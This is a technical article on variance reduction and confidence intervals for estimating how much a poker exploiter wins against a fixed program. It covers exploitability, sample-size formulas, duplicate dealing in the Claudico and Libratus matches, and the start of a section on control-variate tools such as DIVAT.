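# Variance reduction and confidence intervals for estimating an exploiter's winnings

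## What an exploiter's average winnings estimate

An exploiter is an agent trained or built to beat one particular opponent, the victim, whose strategy stays fixed. Researchers use exploiters to measure how much a game-playing program loses to an opponent that targets its weaknesses. Ordinary matches are a poor guide to this. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone, including someone who nearly always picks rock, even though a player who always picked paper would beat that person in almost every round. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) use this example in *DeepStack*, a paper on the poker program of that name, to explain why they did not rely on match results alone.

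An exploiter's score is its average winnings per game. Only the long-run average measures the victim's weakness, and in a game with a lot of luck, the average over a few thousand games can be far from it. Much of the work on reducing this error comes from two-player poker, where luck plays a large part and the stakes are easy to count.

### Heads-up no-limit hold'em

"Heads-up" means two people play. A match consists of many games, called hands. Before each hand, the player in the dealer's seat puts a forced bet, the small blind, into the pot, and the other player puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards. There are four rounds of betting: one before any public cards appear, one after three are dealt face up, and one after each of the fourth and fifth.

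On their turn, a player can fold (give up the hand and everything already in the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (match it and add more). If there is no bet to match, the player can also check (add nothing). "No-limit" means a raise can be as large as the player's remaining chips, called the stack. A bet of the whole stack is called all-in. If nobody folds, the players show their cards, and whoever makes the best five-card combination from their own two cards and the five public cards wins the pot. The players swap seats for the next hand.

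Researchers often adopt the format of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, whatever happened in the hand before. Moravčík and colleagues point out that the rule is there to make each hand an independent sample of the same game.

Researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/h (some write mbb/g, for "per game"). Ten mbb/h equals one big blind per hundred hands, the unit poker players use. Professionals regard 50 mbb/h as a sizable margin.

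### Exploitability, NashConv and a factor of two

A strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face, given what that player can see. Once the victim's strategy is fixed, its opponent no longer has to reason about an adversary who reacts. The game becomes a single-agent problem, with the victim as part of the environment (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). A best response is a strategy that wins as much as possible in this environment. There may be several best responses, but they all win the same amount.

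Exploitability is what a best response wins per game, averaged over both seats. The averaging matters because the seats are rarely worth the same. Suppose that two perfect players would leave the first seat ahead by v per game, and the second seat behind by v. Let b₁ be what a best response wins when the victim sits in the first seat, and b₂ what it wins when the victim sits in the second. In the first seat the victim should have earned v and instead loses b₁, a shortfall of v + b₁. In the second seat its shortfall is b₂ − v. Adding the two gives

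NashConv = (v + b₁) + (b₂ − v) = b₁ + b₂

and the unknown v drops out. Nobody has to solve the game to know how far the victim falls short of perfect play over the two seats together. Exploitability is half of this sum, (b₁ + b₂)/2.

A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb in each hand where it posts the big blind and 500 mbb in each hand where it posts the small blind. Timbers and colleagues list its NashConv as 1.50 big blinds, which is the sum of these two losses. Moravčík and colleagues give its exploitability as 750 mbb/h, which is their average, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes this value as easy to verify.

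Papers define "exploitability" differently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a widely used software library for games, divides NashConv by the number of players, and so do Timbers and colleagues. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the word for the undivided sum in two-player games, as does *Easy as ABCs* (2024). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a project to reproduce earlier results, therefore had to convert published figures to a single convention before comparing them. The safest practice is to state the formula, as *RSD-Poker* (2026) does for the halved version. An exploiter that alternates seats and reports its winnings per hand produces a number on the halved scale, so comparing that number with an undivided NashConv makes the exploiter look half as good as it is.

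### Why the winnings give a lower bound

For small games a computer can work out the best response exactly. Heads-up no-limit hold'em in the competition format has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, which puts that calculation out of reach. An exploiter is the substitute, and the reasoning that connects it to exploitability is short:

exploiter's true average ≤ best response's average = exploitability

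*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) explains the first step. The paper's exploiter plays legal poker, so however crude its method, it cannot win more in expectation than the victim's worst-case opponent. Legal play allows an exploiter to know the victim's full strategy, as this one does, but not to see the victim's cards. Timbers and colleagues likewise keep hidden information out of their exploiter's search, because an agent that acts on it could win more than any best response, and the inequality would fail.

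An evaluator can only estimate the exploiter's true average winnings from a sample. Suppose the evaluator uses the sample to compute a lower confidence bound L that falls below the true average in at least 95% of evaluations. Exploitability is at least as large as the true average, so L is also a lower bound on exploitability, with at least 95% confidence.

The upper end of the interval has no such use, because it limits only what this exploiter wins in the long run, and a better exploiter may win far more. The always-folding player is an example with almost no noise. Moravčík and colleagues report that an exploiter allowed only to fold or call won 250 ± 0 mbb/h from it, while one that could also bet won 750 ± 0. When the victim posts the small blind, it folds at once and the fold-or-call exploiter collects 500 mbb. When the victim posts the big blind, the exploiter calls, the victim has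 no bet to fold to, and the two check through to a showdown that is even on average. The mean of 500 and 0 is 250, and playing more hands would not move it toward 750.

Lisý and Bowling found a more awkward case in a bot they call Full Cards, which distinguishes every combination of cards but plans with only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet, and all-in. Their exploiter lost to it by 536 ± 87 mbb/h when restricted to the same actions, so the upper end of the interval for the exploiter's winnings was −449. A full best response under the same restriction wins 90 mbb/h, so a reader who took the upper end as the most the bot could lose would have been wrong by more than 500 mbb/h. When the exploiter could use other bet sizes late in the hand, it won 2,403 ± 87 mbb/h.

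A negative result such as −536 is a valid lower bound but a useless one, because no victim has an exploitability below zero. An opponent who copied the victim's strategy and alternated seats would break even. Since an exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound, descriptions of them as an approximation call for some caution. *OpenHoldem* (2020), for instance, proposes training an exploiter by reinforcement learning and using its results against the victim "to approximate the exploitability". This approximation errs on the low side, by an amount that cannot be determined from the match results alone.

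### Standard error and confidence intervals

The error from a weak exploiter calls for a better exploiter. The error from having played too few hands is a matter of arithmetic, beginning with the standard deviation per hand (SD), the typical distance of one hand's result from the long-run average. (Precisely, it is the square root of the average squared distance; the squared quantity is the variance.) For independent hands, variances add up, so the total over n hands has variance n × SD² and standard deviation SD × √n. Dividing the total by n to get the average gives

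standard error = SD / √n

which is the standard deviation of the average itself, the amount by which it would typically miss the truth if someone repeated the whole evaluation.

With enough hands, the sample average is approximately normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true average about 95% of the time. The usual two-sided 95% interval is therefore the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the evaluation were repeated many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true average, about 2.5% would lie entirely above it, and about 2.5% would lie entirely below it.

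For a lower bound on exploitability, it doesn't matter if the confidence interval lies entirely below the true value. Lisý and Bowling's exploiter won 3,302 ± 122 mbb/h from Act1, a leading bot of 2016. That is a two-sided 95% interval, so they conclude with 97.5% confidence that Act1's exploitability exceeds 3,180 mbb/h. If 95% confidence is enough, a one-sided interval uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, which reduces the margin to about 102 and raises the lower bound to 3,200. Both calculations assume that the exploiter was chosen beforehand. Picking the most successful of several exploiters from the same results adds an error that neither margin covers.

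### How many hands it takes

An evaluator planning a match needs the formula the other way round. Write z for the multiplier (1.96 or 1.645) and call the distance from the average to either end of the interval the half-width. Then

half-width = z × SD / √n

and solving for n gives

n = (z × SD / half-width)²

For hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds, half the competition's size, a usable SD comes from Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, who measured 25.962 chips per hand at a big blind of 2 chips when a program played itself. That is 12.98 big blinds, or 12,980 mbb. For a 95% interval of ±50 mbb/h, the margin that professionals regard as sizable,

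n = (1.96 × 12,980 / 50)² ≈ 259,000 hands.

The result of a typical hand is about 260 times as large as the quantity of interest, and the number of hands needed grows with the square of the SD divided by the half-width. Halving the half-width therefore takes four times as many hands. Cutting the SD in half reduces the number needed for a given half-width by three quarters, which is why researchers have put so much effort into reducing the variance.

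An evaluator would want more than 259,000 hands to show that an exploiter wins at all. Suppose its true edge is 50 mbb/h. The sample average will fall below 50 about half the time, and whenever it does, the lower end of a ±50 interval will be below zero. The evaluation therefore has only about a 50% chance of establishing this sizable advantage. That probability is called power, and evaluators commonly plan for 80%.

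The number of hands for a given power follows from two requirements. With a one-sided 5% test, the evaluator declares a win only if the sample average exceeds 1.645 standard errors, so that an exploiter with no edge passes just 5% of the time. For an exploiter with a true edge to pass 80% of the time, its edge has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because a normal quantity exceeds its centre minus 0.84 standard errors with probability 80%. The edge must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.84 ≈ 2.49 standard errors, which gives

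n = ((1.645 + 0.84) × SD / edge)²

and about 417,000 hands for an edge of 50 mbb/h. Insisting that a two-sided 95% interval exclude zero puts 1.96 in place of 1.645 and raises the number to about 529,000.

The same two formulas, with the SD still at 12.98 big blinds, give the following for other targets.

| Half-width or true edge (mbb/h) | Hands for a 95% interval of ± that half-width | Hands for 80% power at that edge (one-sided 5% test) |
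|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,036,000 | 1,667,000 |
| 50 | 259,000 | 417,000 |
| 100 | 65,000 | 104,000 |
| 500 | 2,600 | 4,200 |

Small edges take more hands to detect than large ones. A few thousand hands are enough to show that an exploiter wins if it takes several big blinds per hand from its victim, as the one against Act1 did. But a match of 3,000 hands has a standard error of 237 mbb/h, so an exploiter with a true edge of 50 mbb/h would pass the one-sided test only about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for an exploiter with no edge.

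The SD in the table comes from one pairing of players at one stack size. Moravčík and colleagues had their program play professionals with stacks of 200 big blinds, and over 44,852 hands it won 492 ± 220 mbb/h before any correction for luck. The ±220 implies an SD of nearly 24 big blinds per hand. With that SD, an interval of ±50 mbb/h would take about 868,000 hands, more than three times the figure for the shallower stacks. Among the players who completed their 3,000 hands, the half-widths ranged from 575 to 1,019 mbb/h, which implies SDs of roughly 16 to 28 big blinds. An evaluator can use an SD from another match to roughly plan the number of hands, but should compute the final interval from their own match.

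### What the formula takes for granted

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) describes the usual set-up as independent hands between a fixed agent and a fixed opponent. A player is fixed if its probabilities of choosing each move in a given situation stay the same from one hand to the next, which is all the formula requires. The DeepStack program meets this requirement even though it works out its moves during play and picks among them at random.

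A change in the victim during the match does more harm than a change in the exploiter. If the victim learns, its exploitability is no longer a single number, so the average winnings don't bound any fixed quantity. If only the exploiter learns, the average winnings are still a lower bound on the victim's exploitability in expectation, because no version of the exploiter can beat the best response in expectation. However, the usual standard error is no longer valid, because the results of later hands depend on those of earlier ones. Freezing both agents before recording winnings avoids both problems.

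In most poker evaluations, resetting the stacks and reshuffling the cards makes the hands independent. Independence is in question again for the attacks on the Go program KataGo, where there are no cards to shuffle. Burch and colleagues treat the seat as a coin toss at the start of each hand, but real matches alternate seats strictly. Strict alternation gives each seat exactly half of the hands, which removes a little variance, so the simple formula slightly overstates the uncertainty. The evaluator must also choose the number of hands in advance because, as Li and colleagues point out, an ordinary interval is not valid if someone keeps checking it and stops when it looks favourable.

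The normal approximation is the assumption that fits poker least well. Most hands end with a small pot, but occasionally two players bet their whole stacks. In the 71,439 hands from 15 evaluations that Li and colleagues analysed, stacks were 200 big blinds, and the largest result was exactly that amount. One such hand moves the average of a 3,000-hand match by 67 mbb/h, which is more than the edge professionals regard as sizable. Over 259,000 hands, it moves the average by less than 1 mbb/h.

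In a short match these rare pots also distort the interval, because the evaluator estimates the SD from the same hands. The DeepStack results include two examples from players who dropped out early. The uncorrected interval had a half-width of 694 mbb/h after 76 hands against one professional and 18,235 after 32 hands against another. By the usual formula, the first match had an SD of only about 3 big blinds, which is possible only if no hand won or lost as much as 30. In the second match the program lost about 359 big blinds in total, and since the most it can lose in one hand is 200, at least two hands must have gone badly. The players may well have had different styles, but the first interval is probably narrow more because no big pot came up than because the estimate is precise. With the SD of nearly 24 big blinds from all the players' hands together, the half-width at 76 hands would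 be over 5,000 mbb/h, so ±694 understates the uncertainty.

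## Claudico, Libratus and duplicate dealing: poker matches scored by chips

In 2015 and 2017, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University matched two poker programs against teams of professionals at a casino in Pittsburgh. The organisers scored both matches in chips. To reduce the effect of luck, they used tens of thousands of hands and duplicate dealing, which means playing the same cards twice with the seats swapped.

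### The Claudico match

From 24 April to 8 May 2015, the program Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em: Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's three creators, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. The blinds were 50 and 100 chips, and both players began every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Over the 80,000 hands, the humans won 732,713 chips, or 91.6 mbb/h, which is nearly twice the margin that professionals regard as sizable.

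The university announced a "statistical tie", and its press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), explained that the humans' lead was not quite large enough to be statistically significant. Ganzfried calls his own program's loss a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% confidence level but not at the 95% level. Card Player's headline, *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot*, gave the match to the humans, while the line below it reported the university's tie. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) described the same 80,000 hands as a decisive defeat for Claudico.

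### The Libratus match

For the January 2017 rematch, the professionals agreed to play more days and two hands at a time to improve the chance of a significant result, according to the university's announcement, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017). Kim and Les returned with two new teammates. The four played 120,000 hands over 20 days against a new program, Libratus, which won by 147 mbb/h. Its creators, Brown and Sandholm (2017), report 99.98% statistical significance and a p-value of 0.0002, which is the probability of a margin at least this large if neither side had an edge.

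Brown and Sandholm's confidence figures hold if the hands are treated as independent and identically distributed, but both sides adapted during the match. Each night Libratus computed responses to about three of the opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used most and for which it had no exact plan. Brown and Sandholm offer the figures as a guide to how variable the game is, and base their claim of victory as much on the size of the margin as on these figures.

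### Recovering the standard errors

The published significance level and margin of each match give a range for its standard error. A result significant at 90% but not at 95% lies between 1.645 and 1.96 standard errors from zero in a two-sided test, and between 1.28 and 1.645 in a one-sided test. Dividing the margin by these limits gives the range for the standard error, and multiplying that by the square root of the number of hands gives the implied SD per hand.

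| Match and type of test | Margin (mbb/h) | Margin in standard errors | Standard error (mbb/h) | Implied SD per hand (big blinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, two-sided | 91.6 | 1.645 to 1.96 | 47 to 56 | 13.2 to 15.8 |
| Claudico, one-sided | 91.6 | 1.28 to 1.645 | 56 to 71 | 15.8 to 20.2 |
| Libratus, two-sided | 147 | 3.72 | 40 | 13.7 |
| Libratus, one-sided | 147 | 3.54 | 42 | 14.4 |

Ganzfried does not say whether his test was one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided test seems more likely, because it implies an SD close to that of the Libratus match, which had the same stacks, the same style of dealing and two of the same players. If the SD was 14 big blinds in both matches, the standard error for Claudico was about 50 mbb/h, and the 95% interval for the humans' edge was about −5 to 189 mbb/h.

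That interval is too wide to justify calling the match a tie. It only just includes zero, and it also includes edges nearly four times as large as the one professionals consider sizable. To argue that the two sides were about equal, the university would have needed an interval with both ends close to zero. Moravčík and colleagues conclude, more defensibly, that even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate players whose skill differs considerably. If the humans' true edge was 92 mbb/h, a match of this length had only about a 45% chance of producing a significant result, and raising that chance to 80% would have taken roughly 183,000 hands.

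Poker players are used to settling such questions on less evidence. Ganzfried mentions two 15,000-hand challenge matches between professionals, won by 139 and 247 mbb/h. With an SD of 14 big blinds, those margins are 1.2 and 2.2 standard errors.

In measuring Claudico's weakness, the professionals are the exploiter and only the lower end of the interval matters. If Ganzfried's levels are two-sided, the one-sided 95% lower bound is above zero, at about 10 mbb/h if the SD was 14 big blinds. The same result therefore meets one common standard after falling short of another, which is a good reason to choose the test before the match. Claudico also changed during the match. Its creators removed some very large bets from its options partway through, after deciding that it was bluffing with the wrong hands, and a supercomputer kept refining its strategy throughout the event. The bound therefore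 applies, at best, to an average over the versions that played.

The Libratus match is far more significant but of no use for this purpose, because the professionals' average winnings were negative.

Fixing the number of hands in advance also made a difference in 2015. Crowe (2015) reported in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* that the humans led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. That is 149 mbb/h, or about 2.2 standard errors, assuming an SD of 14 big blinds. If the organisers had been free to stop then, they could have announced a statistically significant human victory. The humans won only 28 mbb/h over the remaining 37,900 hands.

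### How duplicate dealing works

The idea comes from bridge. In duplicate bridge, the organisers keep each deal intact and pass it from table to table, so that they can compare players who held the same cards. Heads-up poker needs only two playings of each deal:

1. Shuffle a deck and record its order.
2. Deal a hand with the exploiter in the first seat and the victim in the second, and record the exploiter's result.
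3. Deal the same deck again with the players' seats swapped. The exploiter now holds the cards that the victim held, and the public cards, if the hand gets that far, are the same.
4. Average the exploiter's two results, then shuffle a new deck.

Ganzfried gives the example of a human with a pair of aces who wins 5,000 chips from the computer, which has a pair of kings. On its own, the hand seems to show the human outplaying the computer. In the second playing, the computer has the aces and wins 10,000 chips. Over the two playings, the humans lose 5,000 chips, or 25 big blinds per hand, because the computer won more with the aces than the human did.

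A person would recognise cards they had already played, so a duplicate match against humans needs two people for each deal. In 2007 the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, hosted a match between two professionals and two copies of a program called Polaris in limit hold'em, where all bets have a fixed size. In each of four sessions, each professional played 500 hands against one copy, and the cards that went to the human in one game went to the computer in the other. The organisers compared the humans' combined score with the copies' combined score. Polaris won one session, tied one and lost two.

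The Pittsburgh matches followed the same plan. In 2015 Polk was paired with Les, and Kim with Li. The partners played at the same time in different rooms, each holding the cards that Claudico held against the other. In 2017 one member of each pair played on the casino floor while the other sat in a separate room. This takes a good deal of coordination. For the DeepStack matches, Moravčík and colleagues did not need partners because they used AIVAT, a correction for luck computed from the record of each hand.

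Duplicate matches are easier to schedule between programs than with human players. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, used duplicate dealing in its heads-up events, and researchers still analyse its logs. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, a 2023 paper that does so, defines a player's duplicate score as the chips she wins beyond what her opponent won in the same position, averaged over the two positions. This score is twice her average winnings per hand, so it must be halved before it is compared with a win rate. If Alice wins a₁ in the first seat and a₂ in the second, then Bob won −a₂ in the first seat, and her advantage there is a₁ + a₂. Her advantage in the second seat is the same, so her duplicate score is a₁ + a₂, while her average winnings per hand are (a₁ + a₂)/2.

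### The variance of a pair

Let A and B be the exploiter's results in the two playings of a deal. Suppose both have standard deviation SD, and write ρ for their correlation, which is −1 if the two results always offset each other's luck exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the pair's average is

Var((A + B)/2) = (SD² + SD² + 2ρ × SD²)/4 = SD²(1 + ρ)/2

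The average of two independent hands has variance SD²/2. Duplicate dealing multiplies this by 1 + ρ, so each hand is worth 1/(1 + ρ) independent ones. At ρ = −0.5, the variance of the pair's average is SD²/4, the same as for four independent hands. An interval of ±50 mbb/h that would take 259,000 independent hands then takes about 130,000 duplicate hands, or about 65,000 at ρ = −0.75.

A simple model shows what determines ρ. Suppose that each result consists of the exploiter's true average, a part due to the cards, and a remainder unrelated to the cards. Write C for the variance of the card part and E for the variance of the remainder, so that SD² = C + E. If swapping the seats exactly reverses the card part, the covariance of the two results is −C and

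ρ = −C/(C + E)

The correlation is minus the share of the variance due to the cards. Substituting it into the formula above gives a variance of E/2 for the pair's average. Duplication therefore removes the variance due to the cards and leaves the rest unchanged.

In real poker the reversal is only partial, and ρ can even be positive. For instance, an exploiter may have found a weakness that appears only on certain public cards. It might win a big pot from both seats on those deals and roughly break even on the others. The two results then tend to be high together, so playing each deal twice gives less information than playing two different deals.

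An evaluator could measure directly how much duplicate dealing helps by scoring the same match both ways, once in pairs and once as if the hands were unrelated. The casino matches allow only a rough comparison. The Libratus figures imply an SD of about 14 big blinds, well below the nearly 24 implied by DeepStack's uncorrected results, which came from play with the same stack sizes but no duplicate dealing. If duplication accounted for the whole difference, ρ would be about −0.66. That inference is weak because different players can have very different SDs. Brown and Sandholm's condition also suggests that they may have calculated significance from single hands, in which case the 14 includes no benefit from the pairing.

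Burch and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a no-limit program playing itself. Subtracting an estimate of the luck of the deal from each result lowered the SD by 18%, and so the variance by about a third. Duplicate dealing would achieve the same reduction at ρ = −0.33. Their estimate of luck was crude, so the cards may account for more than a third of the variance.

Littman and Zinkevich write in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that a duplicate pair in limit poker can have lower variance than two independent matches, but they do not say by how much. Their standard errors show how much less noisy limit poker is than no-limit. The winner, Hyperborean, beat the runner-up, BluffBot, by 51 mbb/h over 40,000 hands, with a standard error of 17 mbb/h. A no-limit match of the same length would have a standard error of 70 mbb/h if the SD were 14 big blinds per hand.

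### Why the pair is the unit of analysis

The standard error formula SD/√n assumes n independent results. The two playings of one deal are not independent, so the evaluator should average them and treat each pair as one result. Pairs with separate shuffles are independent, so the standard error is the standard deviation of the pair averages divided by the square root of the number of pairs. This calculation needs no separate estimate of ρ, because the pair averages already reflect it.

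An evaluator who enters all the hands into the formula separately gets the wrong margin of error. At ρ = −0.5 the interval is about 1.4 times too wide, which loses the benefit of dealing every hand twice. At a positive ρ the interval is too narrow, which is worse because the lower bound is then higher than the data support.

When agents learn, an independent observation must span more than two hands. The 2006 competition allowed programs to adapt to each other, so its organisers had them play 1,000 hands, reset them, and had them play the same deals with the seats reversed. Each 2,000-hand pair of matches counted as one observation, so 40,000 hands produced 20 observations and the shorter series of 12,000 hands produced six.

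With so few observations, the standard error is itself uncertain. A 95% interval from 20 match pairs should use a multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96, and one from six should use 2.57. Even this correction can look inadequate. In the shorter series, Hyperborean's match against a program called GS2 had a standard error of 8 mbb/h, while the other five pairings had standard errors between 29 and 56. Six observations are too few to tell whether the luck of the cards cancelled unusually well between those two programs or the six results happened to fall close together.

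Ten years later the same competition had to withdraw results because its matches were not independent. The organisers had run additional matches to distinguish between the top four programs. In *ACPC 2016*, Waugh (2016) told the participants that these matches all used the same sequence of cards, because he had generated random seeds that were longer than the dealing software expected. Seat-swapping did not solve the problem. It offsets the advantage of holding better cards, but a particular sequence can still contain more of the situations that one program plays well. If every match repeats that sequence, adding matches does not average out the advantage.

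### What the same cards leave in

Duplicate dealing does not remove the luck in the players' own random choices. Claudico, for example, had plans for a limited set of bet sizes and randomly matched any other bet to one of them. In one hand, a human raised by slightly less than the smallest raise Claudico had planned for. The program had about a 3% chance of treating such a raise as a call, and this time it did. From then on it greatly underestimated the pot, and on the next round it folded a good hand after putting in about three quarters of its stack, losing about 150 big blinds. This weakness belongs in Claudico's long-run average at its 3% frequency, but how many times it comes up in a match is luck, and dealing the same cards to the human's partner doesn't offset that luck.

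The betting can also differ between the two playings. Suppose the exploiter holds aces, puts in all 200 big blinds before any public cards appear, and loses to the victim's pair of kings when a third king is dealt. In the second playing the exploiter holds the kings but folds to the victim's raise, losing 3 big blinds, and so doesn't benefit from the third king. The pair's total is −203 big blinds, nearly all of it bad luck. Limit poker restricts how much the two pots can differ in size, so duplication should cancel more of the luck there than in no-limit, where Claudico sometimes bet ten times the pot.

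Mirrored cards also make it harder to compare the human partners with each other. Luck that helps one partner hurts the other, so it cancels in their total but counts twice in their difference. The variance of the difference is 2SD²(1 − ρ), which rises as ρ becomes more negative. Li finished 229 mbb/h ahead of Kim, his partner. With an SD of 14 big blinds, that gap is 1.6 standard errors if ρ is zero and 1.3 if ρ is −0.5. The prize formula nevertheless used individual chip totals, which gives about $44,700 for Li and $18,600 for Kim. A fair comparison would give both of them the same cards, as in bridge. Kim lost the least of the four players who faced Libratus, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that high variance makes it impossible to compare the four statistically.

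### Resetting the exploiter and the victim

An agent that remembers the first playing of a deal has a large advantage in the second. It knows its opponent's hand, which it held itself the first time, and every public card it saw then. An exploiter could use this to fold whenever it was going to lose and bet heavily whenever it was going to win, so its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the victim remembered the cards instead, the exploiter's winnings would be too low and would hide a real weakness.

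When both players are programs, the evaluator can avoid the problem without partners or separate rooms. Before each time the cards are played, it restores both agents to their state before the match, clears anything they have stored since, and gives them new random numbers for their actions. The victim needs restoring as well as the exploiter if it keeps a record of past hands.

Some exploiters need to watch the victim for a while before they can win, and a reset after every hand would erase what they had learned. The 2006 competition's format suits them better. The exploiter plays a block of hands against a victim that does not learn, the evaluator resets both, and they replay the block with the seats swapped. The exploiter's average is still a lower bound in expectation, but each pair of blocks counts as only one observation, so a reliable standard error requires enough blocks, not just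 enough hands.

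## DIVAT and MIVAT: correcting for the luck of the cards

Duplicate dealing offsets luck by playing the same cards again. An evaluator with a full record of each hand can instead offset it by estimating how much luck contributed to the exploiter's winnings and subtracting that amount. Researchers at the University of Alberta built two such tools for poker, DIVAT in 2006 and MIVAT in 2009. Both apply an older statistical method, the control variate.

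### The algebra of a control variate

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that tends to move with the result. Write X for the exploiter's result in a hand, W for the control variate and E[W] for its average. The evaluator replaces X with

X − c(W − E[W])

where c is a constant chosen beforehand. Since W − E[W] averages zero, the new quantity has the same average as X for any c. Its variance is

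Var(X) + c² × Var(W) − 2c × Cov(X, W)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if X and W tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The derivative with respect to c is 2c × Var(W) − 2 × Cov(X, W), and setting it to zero gives the best choice:

c = Cov(X, W) / Var(W)

With this c, the variance comes to Var(X) − Cov(X, W)²/Var(W). The squared correlation ρ² is Cov(X, W)² divided by Var(X) × Var(W), so the remaining variance is

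(1 − ρ²) × Var(X)

A negative correlation helps as much as a positive one, because c changes sign with it. Weak correlations help very little. The evaluator still needs three quarters of the original number of hands at ρ = 0.5, but only about a fifth at ρ = 0.9.

In blackjack, a player's winnings can correlate almost perfectly with what a near-optimal strategy would have won on the same deals. David Wolfe subtracted the strategy's winnings from the player's and added back the strategy's average, which he could calculate. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, say this method cut the standard deviation 50-fold. That implies a correlation of about 0.9998 and means the same precision takes 2,500 times fewer hands. Davidson (2014), in *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation*, puts the reduction in hands at 100 to 2,500 times, depending on the number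 of decks and how often the dealer shuffles.

Wolfe's method does not carry over directly to poker. Blackjack has only one player who makes decisions, so the deals determine what the reference strategy would have won. In poker, the reference strategy's winnings also depend on how the opponent would have responded, and the evaluator may not know the opponent's strategy.

### The advantage-sum estimator

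Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, solved this problem by correcting only the events whose probabilities the evaluator knows. In poker these are the deal of the private cards and each deal of public cards. The method needs a value function, a rule that assigns to each point in the game an estimate of the exploiter's expected result from there. At every chance event, the evaluator adds the expected value before the event and subtracts the value after it:

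corrected result = result + sum over chance events of (expected value before − value after)

The expected value before an event is the average of the values after all its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, if the players' four private cards are recorded, 17,296 sets of three public cards can follow, and the evaluator averages the value function over all of them. The correction lowers the exploiter's measured winnings when the cards are good for it and raises them when the cards are bad.

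In a small example game, the deal is high or low with equal chance. On a high deal, the exploiter wins 5 if it bets and 1 if it checks. On a low deal, it breaks even if it bets and loses 4 if it checks. It bets half the time on either deal. Suppose the value function assigns +2 to a high deal and −2 to a low one. These values average to 0, so the correction subtracts 2 from the exploiter's winnings after a high deal and adds 2 after a low one.

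| Deal | Action | Result | Correction | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Bet | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| High | Check | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Low | Bet | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Low | Check | −4 | +2 | −2 |

The four rows are equally likely. Both the original and the corrected results average 0.5, but the correction lowers the variance from 10.25 to 4.25. An evaluator would therefore need only about 41% as many games for an interval of the same width.

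### Why the average stays the same

Suppose the possible outcomes of a chance event have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and the value function assigns them values V₁, V₂, …. The expected value before the event is p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + …. The value after the event has the same average, so the correction for that event averages exactly zero, whatever values the function assigns.

The players' decisions affect which chance events occur, since an early fold, for example, means no more public cards are dealt. But once the game has reached a given point, the players cannot change the probabilities of the cards, so each correction averages zero among the hands that reach that point. The sum of all the corrections therefore averages zero too. This is true regardless of how well anyone plays or whether the evaluator knows either strategy.

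The evaluator must fix the value function before seeing the hands under evaluation. If someone adjusts the values afterward, V₁ and V₂ depend on which outcomes came up, and the two averages no longer have to cancel. Kim and Sandholm (2026) make this the main warning of *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. The hands of the poker program Pluribus, discussed later, show how much such adjustments can distort the estimates.

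### What a bad value function does

A poor value function leaves the average alone but can make the results noisier. In the small game, the exploiter averages 3 on high deals and −2 on low ones, so each deal lies 2.5 from the overall average of 0.5. If the value function assigns +a and −a to the two deals, the correction reduces this distance to 2.5 − a. The exploiter's choice between betting and checking moves the result by a further 2 in either direction. The variance after correction is therefore

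4 + (2.5 − a)²

With a = 0 there is no correction, and the variance stays at 10.25. Any a between 0 and 5 lowers the variance. At a = 6 the value function overstates the luck so much that the variance rises to 16.25. At a = −2 it scores good deals as bad ones, and the variance rises to 24.25.

If the value function's corrections have the right sign but are too large, the evaluator can fix this by multiplying every correction by a constant c, estimated from other hands. In the small game, when a = 6, the right constant is c = 2.5/6.

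The best choice is a = 2.5, which matches the true difference between the deals and leaves a variance of 4. Zinkevich and colleagues prove more generally that exact expected values give the lowest variance of any estimator that stays unbiased whatever the unknown strategies are. They also show that a value function close to the exact one gives a variance close to this minimum.

Step-by-step correction also handles a case that duplicate dealing could not, the hand in which the exploiter lost 200 big blinds with aces against kings. Aces win this match-up about four times in five, so the exploiter's expected result once the chips are in is roughly 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 200 = 120 big blinds. With accurate values, the corrections for the public cards add about 320 big blinds to the actual result of −200, and the exploiter gets credit for about +120, less a deduction for having been dealt aces against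 kings. This doesn't require replaying the deal or depend on how another pair of players would have played it.

### DIVAT: values from a reference strategy

Using the estimator in poker requires a value for each point in the game. Darse Billings supplied these values for two-player limit hold'em with DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool. He wrote a reference strategy by hand and set each value to the expected result if both players followed that strategy for the rest of the hand.

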